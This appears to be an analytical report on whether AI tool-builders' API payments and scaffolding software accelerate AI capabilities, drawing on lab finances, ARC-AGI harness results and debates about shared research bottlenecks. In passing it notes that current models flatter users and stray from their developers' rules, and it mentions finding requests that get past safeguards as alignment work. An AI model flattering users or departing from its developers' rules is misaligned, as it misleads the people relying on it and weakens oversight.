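Extra money may not buy extra chips. If factories or electricity supplies are at their limit, labs with more to spend bid up the price and get chips that other labs would have bought. Suppose chipmakers increase output by *e*% when the price rises by 1%. A 1% rise in total spending on chips then buys about *e*/(1 + *e*)% more of them. Higher prices absorb all the extra money when *e* is 0, half of it when *e* is 1, and a quarter when *e* is 3. Suppliers can expand more easily over several years than over several months, so the same spending may buy almost no extra chips at first but many more later. The supply of researchers also takes time to grow. A lab can hire a researcher from a competitor, but the total number rises only when more people train for the job.

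Anthropic told investors that it secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a payment made today can't have funded the chips training today's model. Paid use may even slow research a little in the short run, because Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, and chips serving customers can't be used for training at the same time.

The accounts do show where most of the computing goes. The research figures here are partly Tom's Hardware's estimates, and they include Anthropic's own internal use of Claude:

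| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Spending on all computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Share spent on serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share spent on training, research and internal use, at least | about 52% | about 66% |

An outside organisation can't assume that its fees mostly pay for serving customers, because Anthropic spends at least twice as much of its computing budget on research and internal use. But between early 2025 and early 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while research computing grew about fivefold, so spending on research computing fell from $1.03 to 36 cents per dollar of revenue. This may be partly because Anthropic ordered much of its 2026 capacity before it knew what its revenue that year would be. If so, 2026 revenue will affect the research budgets of 2027 and 2028.

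The last step is whether more computing brings a better model sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised after the share sale that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. If a lab is holding a model back for safety, more money won't bring it forward. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let in outside evaluators and to slow down further only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. Until Anthropic has given something up to keep Amodei's promise, toolmakers shouldn't rely on it to stop extra computing from bringing better models sooner.

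### How many minutes a payment is worth

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a lab's spending grows by a factor *g* each year, and progress follows the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. After *t* years, with starting spending *S*, progress is

*k*(ln *S* + *t* ln *g*)

where *k* is a constant. If customers add a fraction *f* to the lab's spending, the bracket gains an extra term, ln(1 + *f*). The lab would have made that much progress anyway a little later, and the time it would have taken is

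ln(1 + *f*) / ln *g* years.

The logarithm doesn't matter much. Shah's reasoning against Conjecture implies that the formula holds whenever more spending means more progress.

If an organisation pays Anthropic $1 million a year, *f* is about 0.000015, because Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026 was $65 billion. If spending triples every year, the organisation's payments bring progress forward by about 7 minutes. If all the companies that build applications on the lab's models together added 30%, they would bring progress forward by about three months. The tripling and the 30% are assumptions. The table also shows other growth rates, because Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about 4.3 times what it had been a year before, and growth could also slow sharply. The table's middle row represents a customer of about the average size of Anthropic's five largest,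 which together supply about a quarter of its revenue.

| Added to the lab's spending | Spending grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 4.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year | 20 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 44 days | 16 days | 12 days |
| 30% | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |

A customer's money matters more when growth is slow, because the lab would have taken longer to find it elsewhere.

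Dividing by revenue assumes that the lab spends each new dollar the way it spends the rest. If the whole $1 million went on computing, it would be divided instead by the lab's computing bill, which ran at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, and the estimate would rise from 7 minutes to 12. If investors also added money as in the calculation above, and the lab spent it, the estimate would be just under half an hour. It could be close to zero if the supply of chips limits how much computing the lab can buy, or if the lab would otherwise have drawn on its savings. It would also be smaller if progress depends on what all the labs spend together, because $1 million is a smaller fraction of that total.

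The effect doesn't accumulate from year to year either. If an organisation's bill grows as fast as the lab, the lead stays at 7 minutes. If the bill stays at $1 million, the lead shrinks to about two and a half minutes after a year.

On the invented extinction figure used earlier, losing seven minutes means about 135 more deaths in expectation. A better defence than the small size of the loss is that the organisation can easily offset it. Christiano guesses that losing a month does ten times as much harm as advancing safety research by a month does good. On that guess, the organisation would have to advance safety research by about 75 minutes, or roughly 300 hours of work if the field has 1,000 people working 40-hour weeks. The invented research assistant that saved safety researchers 200 hours a week would offset the effect of its API spending in less than two weeks, but it would not offset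 the much larger number of hours it saved capability researchers.

### One customer and all customers

There is no contradiction between 7 minutes and three months. Adding 30% to $65 billion takes 19,500 customers at $1 million each, and 19,500 times 7 minutes is about 100 days. (The formula gives 87 for all of them at once, because each addition counts for slightly less than the one before.)

How much of the three months an organisation should be held responsible for depends on what it is deciding. If it is choosing whether to sign up for an API, and its choice doesn't affect anyone else's, 7 minutes is the right figure. Attributing the full three months to each of the 19,500 would count the same harm 19,500 times.

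A funder that supports many teams, or anyone proposing a rule for a whole field, should use a larger figure. But this field is much smaller than all application builders combined. Suppose 100 organisations build alignment and governance tools and each spends $1 million a year on models. Together they would bring AI forward by about 12 hours. If they all stopped paying, the companies selling customer-service bots and coding assistants would continue to pay, and nearly all of the three-month speed-up would remain.

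The participant in the 2023 debate who thought labs weren't short of money said the answer might change for someone in a coalition big enough for a lab to notice, someone whose own bill was significant, or someone whose use led others to sign up. The last exception applies to many toolmakers. An organisation that teaches 50 government departments to depend on a rented model should count their bills as well as its own, at least for departments that wouldn't soon have bought something similar.

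### Paying to offset the harm

Some customers accept that their payments do a little harm and try to offset it. In 2023 one ChatGPT subscriber, who expected to spend $480 over two years, gave $240 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The subscriber granted that a donor who wants only to do the most good should give wherever money helps most, regardless of the harm being offset. But a public pledge could show others that someone cared enough to pay, and so help people act together.

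That donor simply matched the subscription. In late 2025 another donor, who subscribed to Claude, built a model to work out what the right amount would be. It multiplies four quantities:

donation per dollar spent = *V* × *E* × *H* / *X*

*V* is how much a dollar of revenue adds to a lab's valuation. The donor used $7 as a middle estimate because start-ups typically sold for seven times their revenue, although Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue. *E* is the share of its valuation that a lab raises and spends, which the donor put at 5% to 20%. *X* is what frontier AI companies would spend in 2026, estimated at $66 billion. *H* is the cost of cancelling all the harm these companies do. The donor assumed that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough.

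Suppose *V* is 7, *E* is 10% and *H* is $5 billion. Each dollar of subscription then adds 70 cents to AI spending, and the customer owes 0.7 × 5/66, or about 5 cents. Across many combinations of values, the donor's model gave a median of 6 cents but a mean of 87 cents. The mean is much higher because a few combinations make the harm very large. Someone who wants to cover the expected harm would therefore need to give 87 cents, even though the model implies that this is probably far too much.

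The donor admitted having "no clue" what *H* is and called the assumption that money alone could make AI safe "clearly false". Other doubts were whether a donation does as much good as the average safety dollar, whether giving Anthropic money might be good because it is the least unsafe lab, and whether anyone should offset a harm instead of avoiding it. The donor decided to give a dollar for every dollar spent, the subscriber's rule from 2023.

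The model has other problems. The donor reached $66 billion by assuming that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised $63 billion, that this money would last 18 months, and that the three made up half of the industry. Those assumptions actually give $84 billion a year, which would lower the mean to about 68 cents. A larger problem is that the model counts the money a lab raises because its revenue went up, but leaves out the revenue itself, which the lab can also spend. With 66 cents of each dollar left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, including the revenue would nearly double the 70 cents in the example.

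The accounts show that Anthropic raised about 7% of its valuation in November 2026, well within the donor's range for *E*. But Anthropic had so far kept most of what it raised, which casts doubt on the model's assumption that it spends the money it raises.

For an organisation with a $1 million API bill, the mean implies a donation of $870,000 and the median $60,000. An alignment organisation might reply that the several million dollars it already spends on safety work each year should count towards this. That is fair if its work does at least as much good per dollar as the charities it would otherwise donate to. That depends on how useful the tool is and who uses it, neither of which can be inferred from the API bill.

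## Whether software built around an unchanged model is a capability gain

Toolmakers write software around the models they pay for, and that software could affect AI progress far more than the payments do. A customer's $1 million speeds up a lab's progress by minutes, whereas anyone who reads about a good technique for getting more out of a model can use it. The effect depends on how much such software adds to what a system can do, and whether labs then build the gain into later models.

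### How a scaffold raises performance

A model that answers a hard question in one attempt has to get everything right. A scaffold eases this requirement by dividing the task, supplying tools and returning error messages.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software has to select what to keep. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested the effect of this selection by showing a small OpenAI model a fact, giving it routine work, and then asking it to pick the fact from ten options. With the whole history available, the model was right in all 200 trials. When the software dropped the oldest text and the model couldn't look the fact up, it was right in 7.5% of trials, about as often as by guessing. When it could look the fact up, it did so and was right every time. Without lookup, adding one sentence that invited the model to repeat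 anything worth remembering raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 28.5%.

A scaffold can also sample several answers from the model and choose among them. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of its attempts, and a set of tests always identifies a correct program. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. With ten attempts, the system solves the problem more than four times as often as with one, at up to ten times the cost, although the model is unchanged.

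The gain depends on how well the software can check the programs. If it had no tests and picked one of the ten programs at random, it would still be right 20% of the time. If its tests passed every correct program and one in ten wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts, 20 correct programs and 8 wrong ones would pass. Only 71% of the programs that passed would be correct, however many attempts the software made.

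### Gains expressed as training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a reading test are different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The paper takes a model's score with a technique and estimates how much computing power it would take to train a model that scored as well without it. It then divides that estimate by the computing power used to train the original model. Toolformer, a small model that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20.

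Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. But many of these involved fine-tuning, including Toolformer, so the range doesn't describe what software can do with an unchanged model. Three of the techniques with an estimated gain needed no training at all:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
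| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that divides up work and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on one programming test | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They also pointed out that extra training tends to help with everything, while these techniques often help with only one kind of task.

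A gain measured in training compute can be converted into time. If the compute used to train the best models quadrupled every year, a ninefold gain would equal about 19 months of growth. That figure would apply only to tasks where the technique worked, and publishing the technique would bring those abilities forward by the full 19 months only if nobody else would have found it in that time.

### One model with two scores

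The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A system earns credit for each level it completes, but less credit if it uses more moves than people do. For example, a system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1% of the credit for that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses on games it keeps private. Its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness gives the model its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and summarises the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

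| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort with the Provider Adapter than at its highest effort with the Standard harness. The better results also cost less, so extra computation does not explain the higher score.

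Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the new model scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. Changing the harness then added another 37 points. By this count, the model accounts for more of the rise than the harness does, though the split might differ if someone had first given Sol the better harness.

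OpenAI had done roughly that in July on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, which are easier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that the test was to blame for a poor score, but Lencevicius found a similar effect in a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four games, the model's scores under the two harnesses differed by 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of that gap. The 86% figure is rough because he ran each configuration only once per game.

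OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes that reasoning. The Provider Adapter mostly gives Astra back something it had been trained to use, so the 37-point gain doesn't show that software added that much to Astra's abilities. OpenAI's own products already keep earlier reasoning in view, so an outside developer who adopted the same settings would only be catching up with them.

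The two scores show that a test result measures a model together with the software around it. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, since the same weights may do far better with different software. The ability behind a high score may also be narrow. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

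Outsiders have also built harnesses that do much more than restore a model's memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites several that people designed for these games and that score 100 on the public set, with Sol among the models used. The same weights have therefore scored 13, 38 and 100 on the same 25 games. The score of 100 partly reflects the work of the designers, who could study the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that a program that replays recorded human moves would also score 100%.

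Vendors sometimes overstate how much their software adds to a model. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score when run with Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, to the model's official score of 30.16%. The higher score comes from 25 games, apparently the public ones, while the official score comes from the harder hidden set. The software probably helps a great deal, but the 70-point difference exaggerates how much.

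### Choosing among 29 answers

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a case in which an outsider did get more from the models than their developers had. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier benchmark of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares being transformed, and the solver has to work out the next one. Working alone, Land wrote software that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three companies' models. Some answers come from a text description of the puzzle, some from a picture and some from programs that the models write. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind every answer, and each picks the two answers it rates most likely to be right.

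Land used judges instead of taking the most common answer because the models tended to make the same mistake on the hardest puzzles. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test cases right than a majority vote would have. On one puzzle, the system failed because all 29 answers were wrong.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
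| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 at its X-High setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by Poetiq, a start-up | 54% | about $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

The figures for Gemini come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. (Land's abstract gives 54% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his own table credits it to Poetiq.)

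Land's system beat the strongest model inside it by 20 points, at about 20 times the price, partly because failed requests had to be repeated. This was a real gain in what a system could do in early 2026, made without changing any model's weights, but it seems to have been short-lived. By the time ARC Prize announced the result, seven weeks after Land submitted the system, new models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Land expects new models to keep doing this, and thinks the system's design will matter more than its score. So the software probably made that level of performance available months earlier, at $39 a puzzle.

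### Techniques that end up inside the model

A scaffold can matter long after better models have surpassed it, if labs train its technique into those models. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best example. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the idea from outside research on GPT-3, through internal projects at OpenAI, to o1, a commercial OpenAI model with the reasoning built in. The researchers who prompted GPT-3 did not change the model, but their technique shaped how labs trained its successors. As described earlier, Conjecture and Christiano disagreed about how much the spread of this technique sped up progress.

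Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC benchmarks, expect the same to happen again. They found that the harnesses they had seen so far were each specific to one domain, but they expect labs to eventually put general improvements behind their APIs. Compaction is an ordinary example. Developers can write their own software to summarise a long conversation, but OpenAI now offers this as a setting.

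This makes it less reassuring that new models soon overtake scaffolds. A scaffold leaves no lasting gain if a new model overtakes it by being larger, but if the new model does so because the lab copied the scaffold's technique, the gain becomes permanent and every customer gets it.

Ought's research assistant Elicit shows that changing a model's weights is a poor indicator of whether a project advances capabilities. Ought was one of the first users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3. It wanted one-sentence answers drawn from the abstracts of papers, but GPT-3 often gave irrelevant answers or made things up. Fine-tuning made the answers more relevant, but at first the model made things up even more, until Ought trained it on better examples. The resulting model was better at one small task. Ought also wrote software to run long chains of model requests in parallel, which it thought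 was probably among the most elaborate uses of language models anywhere. That software changed no weights, but a developer could have applied the same method to almost any complicated task, so if either part of Elicit advanced capabilities, it was more likely the software than the fine-tuning.

### What labs may learn from a customer's requests

Labs could also learn from what customers send them. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023, and it has offered free usage to some customers who choose to share their data. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms also ruled out training on business customers' content, though the company ran a voluntary programme for developers willing to share their coding sessions. Companies revise these terms, so a toolmaker would need to check the version it signed.

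If a customer declines to share data, the defaults prevent the lab from training its next model on the customer's prompts and the answers to them, which closes one part of the feedback route. The lab's engineers can still read the customer's published paper, copy its open-source code or try its product. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, could spread without its discoverers' private data because the idea can be explained in a sentence.

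Both companies have also barred customers from using their services to build competing models. This rule protects the companies' business, but it doesn't prevent a customer from writing a better scaffold, which the companies are then free to adopt. The rule therefore doesn't show that a toolmaker's work can't advance capabilities.

### Whether evaluators should get the most out of a model

People who test models for dangerous abilities also build scaffolds, and critics have accused them of advancing capabilities. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, makes this accusation against METR and against AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. He argues that if their software is worse than what companies build, they miss abilities the models have and give people false confidence. If it is as good, he says, they are doing "public competitive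 elicitation & amplification work".

This rests on his view that people consistently underestimate how much more they could get from existing models. He argues that anyone who wants to show that a model is safe has to be better at eliciting its capabilities than the engineers who will work on it over the next several years. As evidence, he cites coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code, which he says perform so well mainly because of their scaffolding.

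Other participants in the discussion thought he exaggerated. One noted that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 67% on a well-known programming benchmark with nothing but a command line, and 74% with a better scaffold. METR had worked hard on its own scaffolds and beaten many commercial ones on its tests, but it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the labs to train their models better. If so, METR did little to advance capabilities, but an evaluator whose scaffolds add little also won't uncover much hidden ability.

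The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that each side is right about different tasks. In that programming example, a good scaffold scored seven points higher than a minimal one. The difference was several times as large in long games where a model has to remember what it has worked out. Good software is therefore more useful to an evaluator who tests agents over days or weeks, but publishing it would also give others a larger capability gain.

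The best defence of strong elicitation is that the public can't prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. Someone who judged Sol by its official score of 7.8% would have thought it could do almost nothing in an unfamiliar setting. But the same weights could finish the public games with better software, and people who wanted to exploit the model would have had a strong incentive to write that software. Evaluators can also argue that using up an overhang early makes progress less abrupt.

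Evaluators can also avoid some of the dilemma. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level that people consider dangerous, in case better software later makes it more capable. Evaluators would then not need to build the best possible scaffold, though somebody would still have to estimate how large the buffer should be. Evaluators can also publish a score and keep the method private, but this makes the score harder for others to verify, so it seems worth doing only when the method is new and works on many tasks. Evaluators who use scaffolds that companies already sell don't give those companies anything new.

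### Telling a narrow tool from a general gain

Whether a scaffold advances capabilities beyond its own users depends mostly on how general and new it is, whether its makers publish it, and how easily others can copy it.

A harness's generality has to be tested on tasks that its makers didn't have in mind. Researchers at Duke built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised its score on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Lehmann and Vahdati tested 27 harnesses that AI models had written for themselves. Each model revised its harness twice after seeing how it did on five games. Scores on those five rose by 8.4 points on average, but scores on 20 other games rose by only 2.8, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true improvement could have been zero. A developer who reports gains only on the tasks used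 to develop a harness will therefore tend to overstate how general it is. Lower generality strengthens the claim that the harness does little for AI progress.

Publication matters because a private scaffold helps only the people who use it. *PRO-LONG* (July 2026) describes a way to keep a game's full history in a file that the model can search with code. Within months, Strands Agents had built the method into a harness whose code anyone can download.

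The novelty of new software should be measured against the best software already available, because few serious users work with a bare model. *PRO-LONG* came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harnesses, so by score alone it added nothing. But it used between a quarter and a sixth as many tokens (the units of text that labs charge for), and a saving that large makes an ability affordable to many more people.

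How easily others can copy a scaffold depends on which part of it improves performance. A general technique spreads much faster than a carefully assembled collection of examples or legal clauses. AI models are making code easier to copy, since the best harness Lehmann and Vahdati's models wrote came close to the maximum score.

| | Invented policy-comparison tool | Land's puzzle solver | Chain-of-thought prompting |
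|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Low: it compares rules | Moderate: he built it for grid puzzles, but the judging method might work elsewhere | High: it helps with most kinds of reasoning |
| Publication | Up to its makers | Full: he released the code and the records of his public test | Full |
| Novelty | Low: search and comparison are standard | Moderate: he combined known methods in a new way | High at the time |
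| Ease of copying | Low for its collection of clauses, high for its prompts | High for the code, though running it is expensive | Very high: it takes one sentence |

These features reinforce one another. A tool that only compares incident-reporting rules contributes almost nothing to AI progress even if its makers publish everything, and even a very good general technique contributes little while it stays inside a small organisation. The risk comes when a narrow tool contains a general technique, such as a new way to make a model catch its own mistakes. Its makers can publish the legal material and withhold the technique, but then other alignment and governance organisations can't use it either.

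## Whether tools for alignment work speed up capability work as much

Toolmakers can keep a general technique private, but an alignment tool is useful only once alignment researchers have it. Their work is much like that of capability researchers, since both groups read machine-learning papers, write training code and run experiments. Some people conclude that the same obstacles slow both groups, so a tool that removes an obstacle for one removes it for the other. Others think toolmakers can favour alignment by choosing what they build and whom they build it with.

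### The shared-bottleneck argument

Some alignment researchers want to speed up progress on the AI abilities their work needs, especially philosophical and conceptual reasoning, so that AI can take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. In 2026, a critic gave two reasons against the plan.

Alignment and capability research probably share their bottlenecks. Current models are bad at messy conceptual questions and unreliable at tasks with no known right answer. These faults make them poor at alignment research and also at capability decisions, for example which of ten new architectures deserves a month of computing. A tool that fixed these faults would speed up both fields, leaving less time for people whose work needs calendar time. One critic's examples of such work were campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing ways to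 verify how others use computing power.

The critic's other reason is that alignment research may need trustworthy AI more than it needs AI that reasons better. Before people hand conceptual research to AI, they need it to be both good at the research and trustworthy. Models will probably get better at the research as they become generally more capable, whether or not anyone in alignment pushes for it. Making them trustworthy is harder, because models still flatter users and stray from their developers' rules, and nobody can reliably prevent this. If the critic is right, working directly on trustworthiness would do at least as much good, with less spillover into capabilities.

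The argument about trust applies mainly to agents that replace researchers. It is weak for a literature assistant, because its users read the papers and judge for themselves. The argument about shared bottlenecks applies to any tool that improves how a model reasons, including a scaffold around an unchanged model. As evidence, the critic pointed out that training on logic puzzles has improved models' mathematics, and that chain-of-thought prompting led to reasoning models.

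Two examples don't show that every gain carries over to other tasks. The critic offered to reconsider if someone could show a method that improved a narrow ability but didn't work elsewhere. The Duke harness, which helped Claude with one puzzle game but not another, is arguably such a method, though playing a puzzle game is very different from doing philosophy.

The critic also noticed that people who want to improve conceptual reasoning tend to think it will be easy because labs neglect it, yet dismiss the spillover into capabilities because labs have already found the easy gains. Both claims can be true only if conceptual reasoning is of little use for capability research, which is the point in dispute.

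### Building tools that favour alignment

*LLMs for Alignment Research*, a 2024 essay by a researcher who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, makes the opposite case. When a model wrote bad code, the researcher could point out errors until the code worked, but when the same model discussed alignment theory, it produced "garbage". It agreed with everything, repeated the researcher's own points and usually reasoned badly when it tried to reason. The contrast was puzzling because both tasks turn a description in ordinary language into a formal one.

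The essay acknowledges that this was one person's impression. It also says that models help beginners more than experts, so the difference might only show that its author was better at safety research than at programming. Colleagues suggested that models had been trained on far less mathematical philosophy than code, or that philosophy is harder.

The essay concludes that making models more useful for safety research than for capability research should be a safety priority. It proposes pairing engineers with safety researchers who are doing their own research. The researcher would mark what is wrong with a model's answer, choose or write a correction, and see how the correction would change the model's behavior. As corrections accumulated, the model would become something like a wiki for the field.

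A tool that teaches a model why earlier proposals for controlling advanced AI failed favours alignment work because of what the model learns. That knowledge is very useful to someone writing the next proposal but helps very little with making training cheaper. The tool's feedback software doesn't favour alignment in this way, since a capability team could use it just as well to teach a model about training runs.

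Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and "garbage" no longer describes their alignment work as a whole. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, though Chen and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to open-ended research. The 2024 essay made a similar distinction between theory and code, since only code can be run.

### Why ease of checking matters

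Developers make a model better at programming by having it attempt a problem thousands of times, testing each attempt, and reinforcing the ones that pass. A scaffold that picks the best of ten programs also relies on such tests. Neither method works well when only experts can tell a good answer from a bad one and those experts disagree.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided that they are easy to check and need few new ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI R&D suits current models because much of it is verifiable and they can improve a score step by step. He also said that companies are trying hard to make models good at it. One reader of his forecast suggested that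 AI also does well at such software tasks because they are easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole.

Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take a misaligned action once people rely on it, which they can't observe in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that they have to use stand-ins, such as behavioural tests or experiments on weaker models, and that inferring anything about alignment from these takes difficult judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that this difference may make safety research harder to speed up, though it says the evidence is limited.

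The same paper reports that AI can sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research idea will do better on a benchmark. Developers can train this skill, which looks like judgement, because running the experiment eventually shows which prediction was right. Nobody has a similar set of results showing which theories about much more capable systems are true.

Still, each field has work of both kinds:

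| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Making a training run cheaper; raising a mathematics score | Inventing an architecture; judging whether a small result will hold at large scale |
| Alignment research | Reducing flattery on a benchmark; finding requests that get past a safeguard | Judging whether a test of deception really measures deception; assessing a theory of future systems |

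A tool that is good at the checkable work in the left-hand column helps capability research more than alignment research if capability researchers spend more of their time on that work, which seems likely. This is a problem for Ought's argument that a more useful research assistant would help safety in proportion, because the gains from better models go disproportionately to whichever field has more checkable work.

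Work can also pass a check without being good. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject many programs that pass a well-known benchmark's tests. It also warns that ability at tasks like coming up with research ideas may build up before anyone notices it in daily use, and then seem to appear suddenly. If so, the gap that toolmakers see today may not last.

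Elicit, the research assistant that Ought started, is trying to close the gap. In Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an April update for investors, the company lists three possible responses to it:

- Apply AI to easily checked tasks in the places that matter most.
- Turn hard-to-check tasks into easy-to-check ones.
- Support hard-to-check work in other ways, such as new forms of collaboration between people and AI.

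Elicit mainly does the second. Besides dividing questions into steps, it traces each claim to its source and looks for inconsistencies, so that both people and models can check the answer. Its main market so far is health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective a treatment is. About 30% of the 20 largest drug companies have signed enterprise agreements with Elicit.

Elicit's sales to drug companies do little to help AI labs, but its method might help them a lot. Elicit says that making a task easier for the model to verify is "the key requirement to get scalable work out of models". If it found a general way to do that, capability researchers could apply it to the tasks in the right-hand column of their own row. Of the projects described here, this one best fits the shared-bottleneck argument, because a solution would be very valuable to both fields.

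### Agents on open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without a score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

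The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the software running the agents. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed experts beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

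A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Even so, two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Labs have also released stronger models since.

One research question was about controlling how models behave and the other was ordinary machine learning. The agents failed at both for similar reasons, so the result doesn't show that they are worse at alignment than at capabilities. They lacked judgement about which evidence would settle a question and when to start again, so a tool that supplied it would help anyone doing open-ended research.

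It is unclear how much a tool that improves research judgement would help a frontier lab. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If labs can make most of their progress by improving scores, alignment needs better research judgement more than capability work does, so the tool favours alignment. If labs are running short of ideas, the tool could speed up their capability work just as much. Both sides of the argument about bottlenecks depend on which of these is true, and outsiders have little evidence to settle it.

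The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. If they can reliably recognise good research, research skill would become much easier to check, and developers could use the reviewers to train better researchers. But these reviewers saw only bad papers, so their rejections don't show that they could recognise a good one. Capability researchers would probably also want an automated reviewer built for alignment papers.

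### How far safety research depends on frontier models

If alignment research could advance only when models became more capable, alignment and capability research would share their largest bottleneck. A 2026 study examined this using 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each one's central result depended on frontier capabilities, from 1 to 4, and found enough evidence to score 477 of them. The highly cited group is the top quarter by citations per year.

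| Score | What the central result needed | All 477 | 96 highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No AI model at all (1), or only models well behind the frontier (2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | Abilities or access found only at the frontier | 2.7% | 7.3% |

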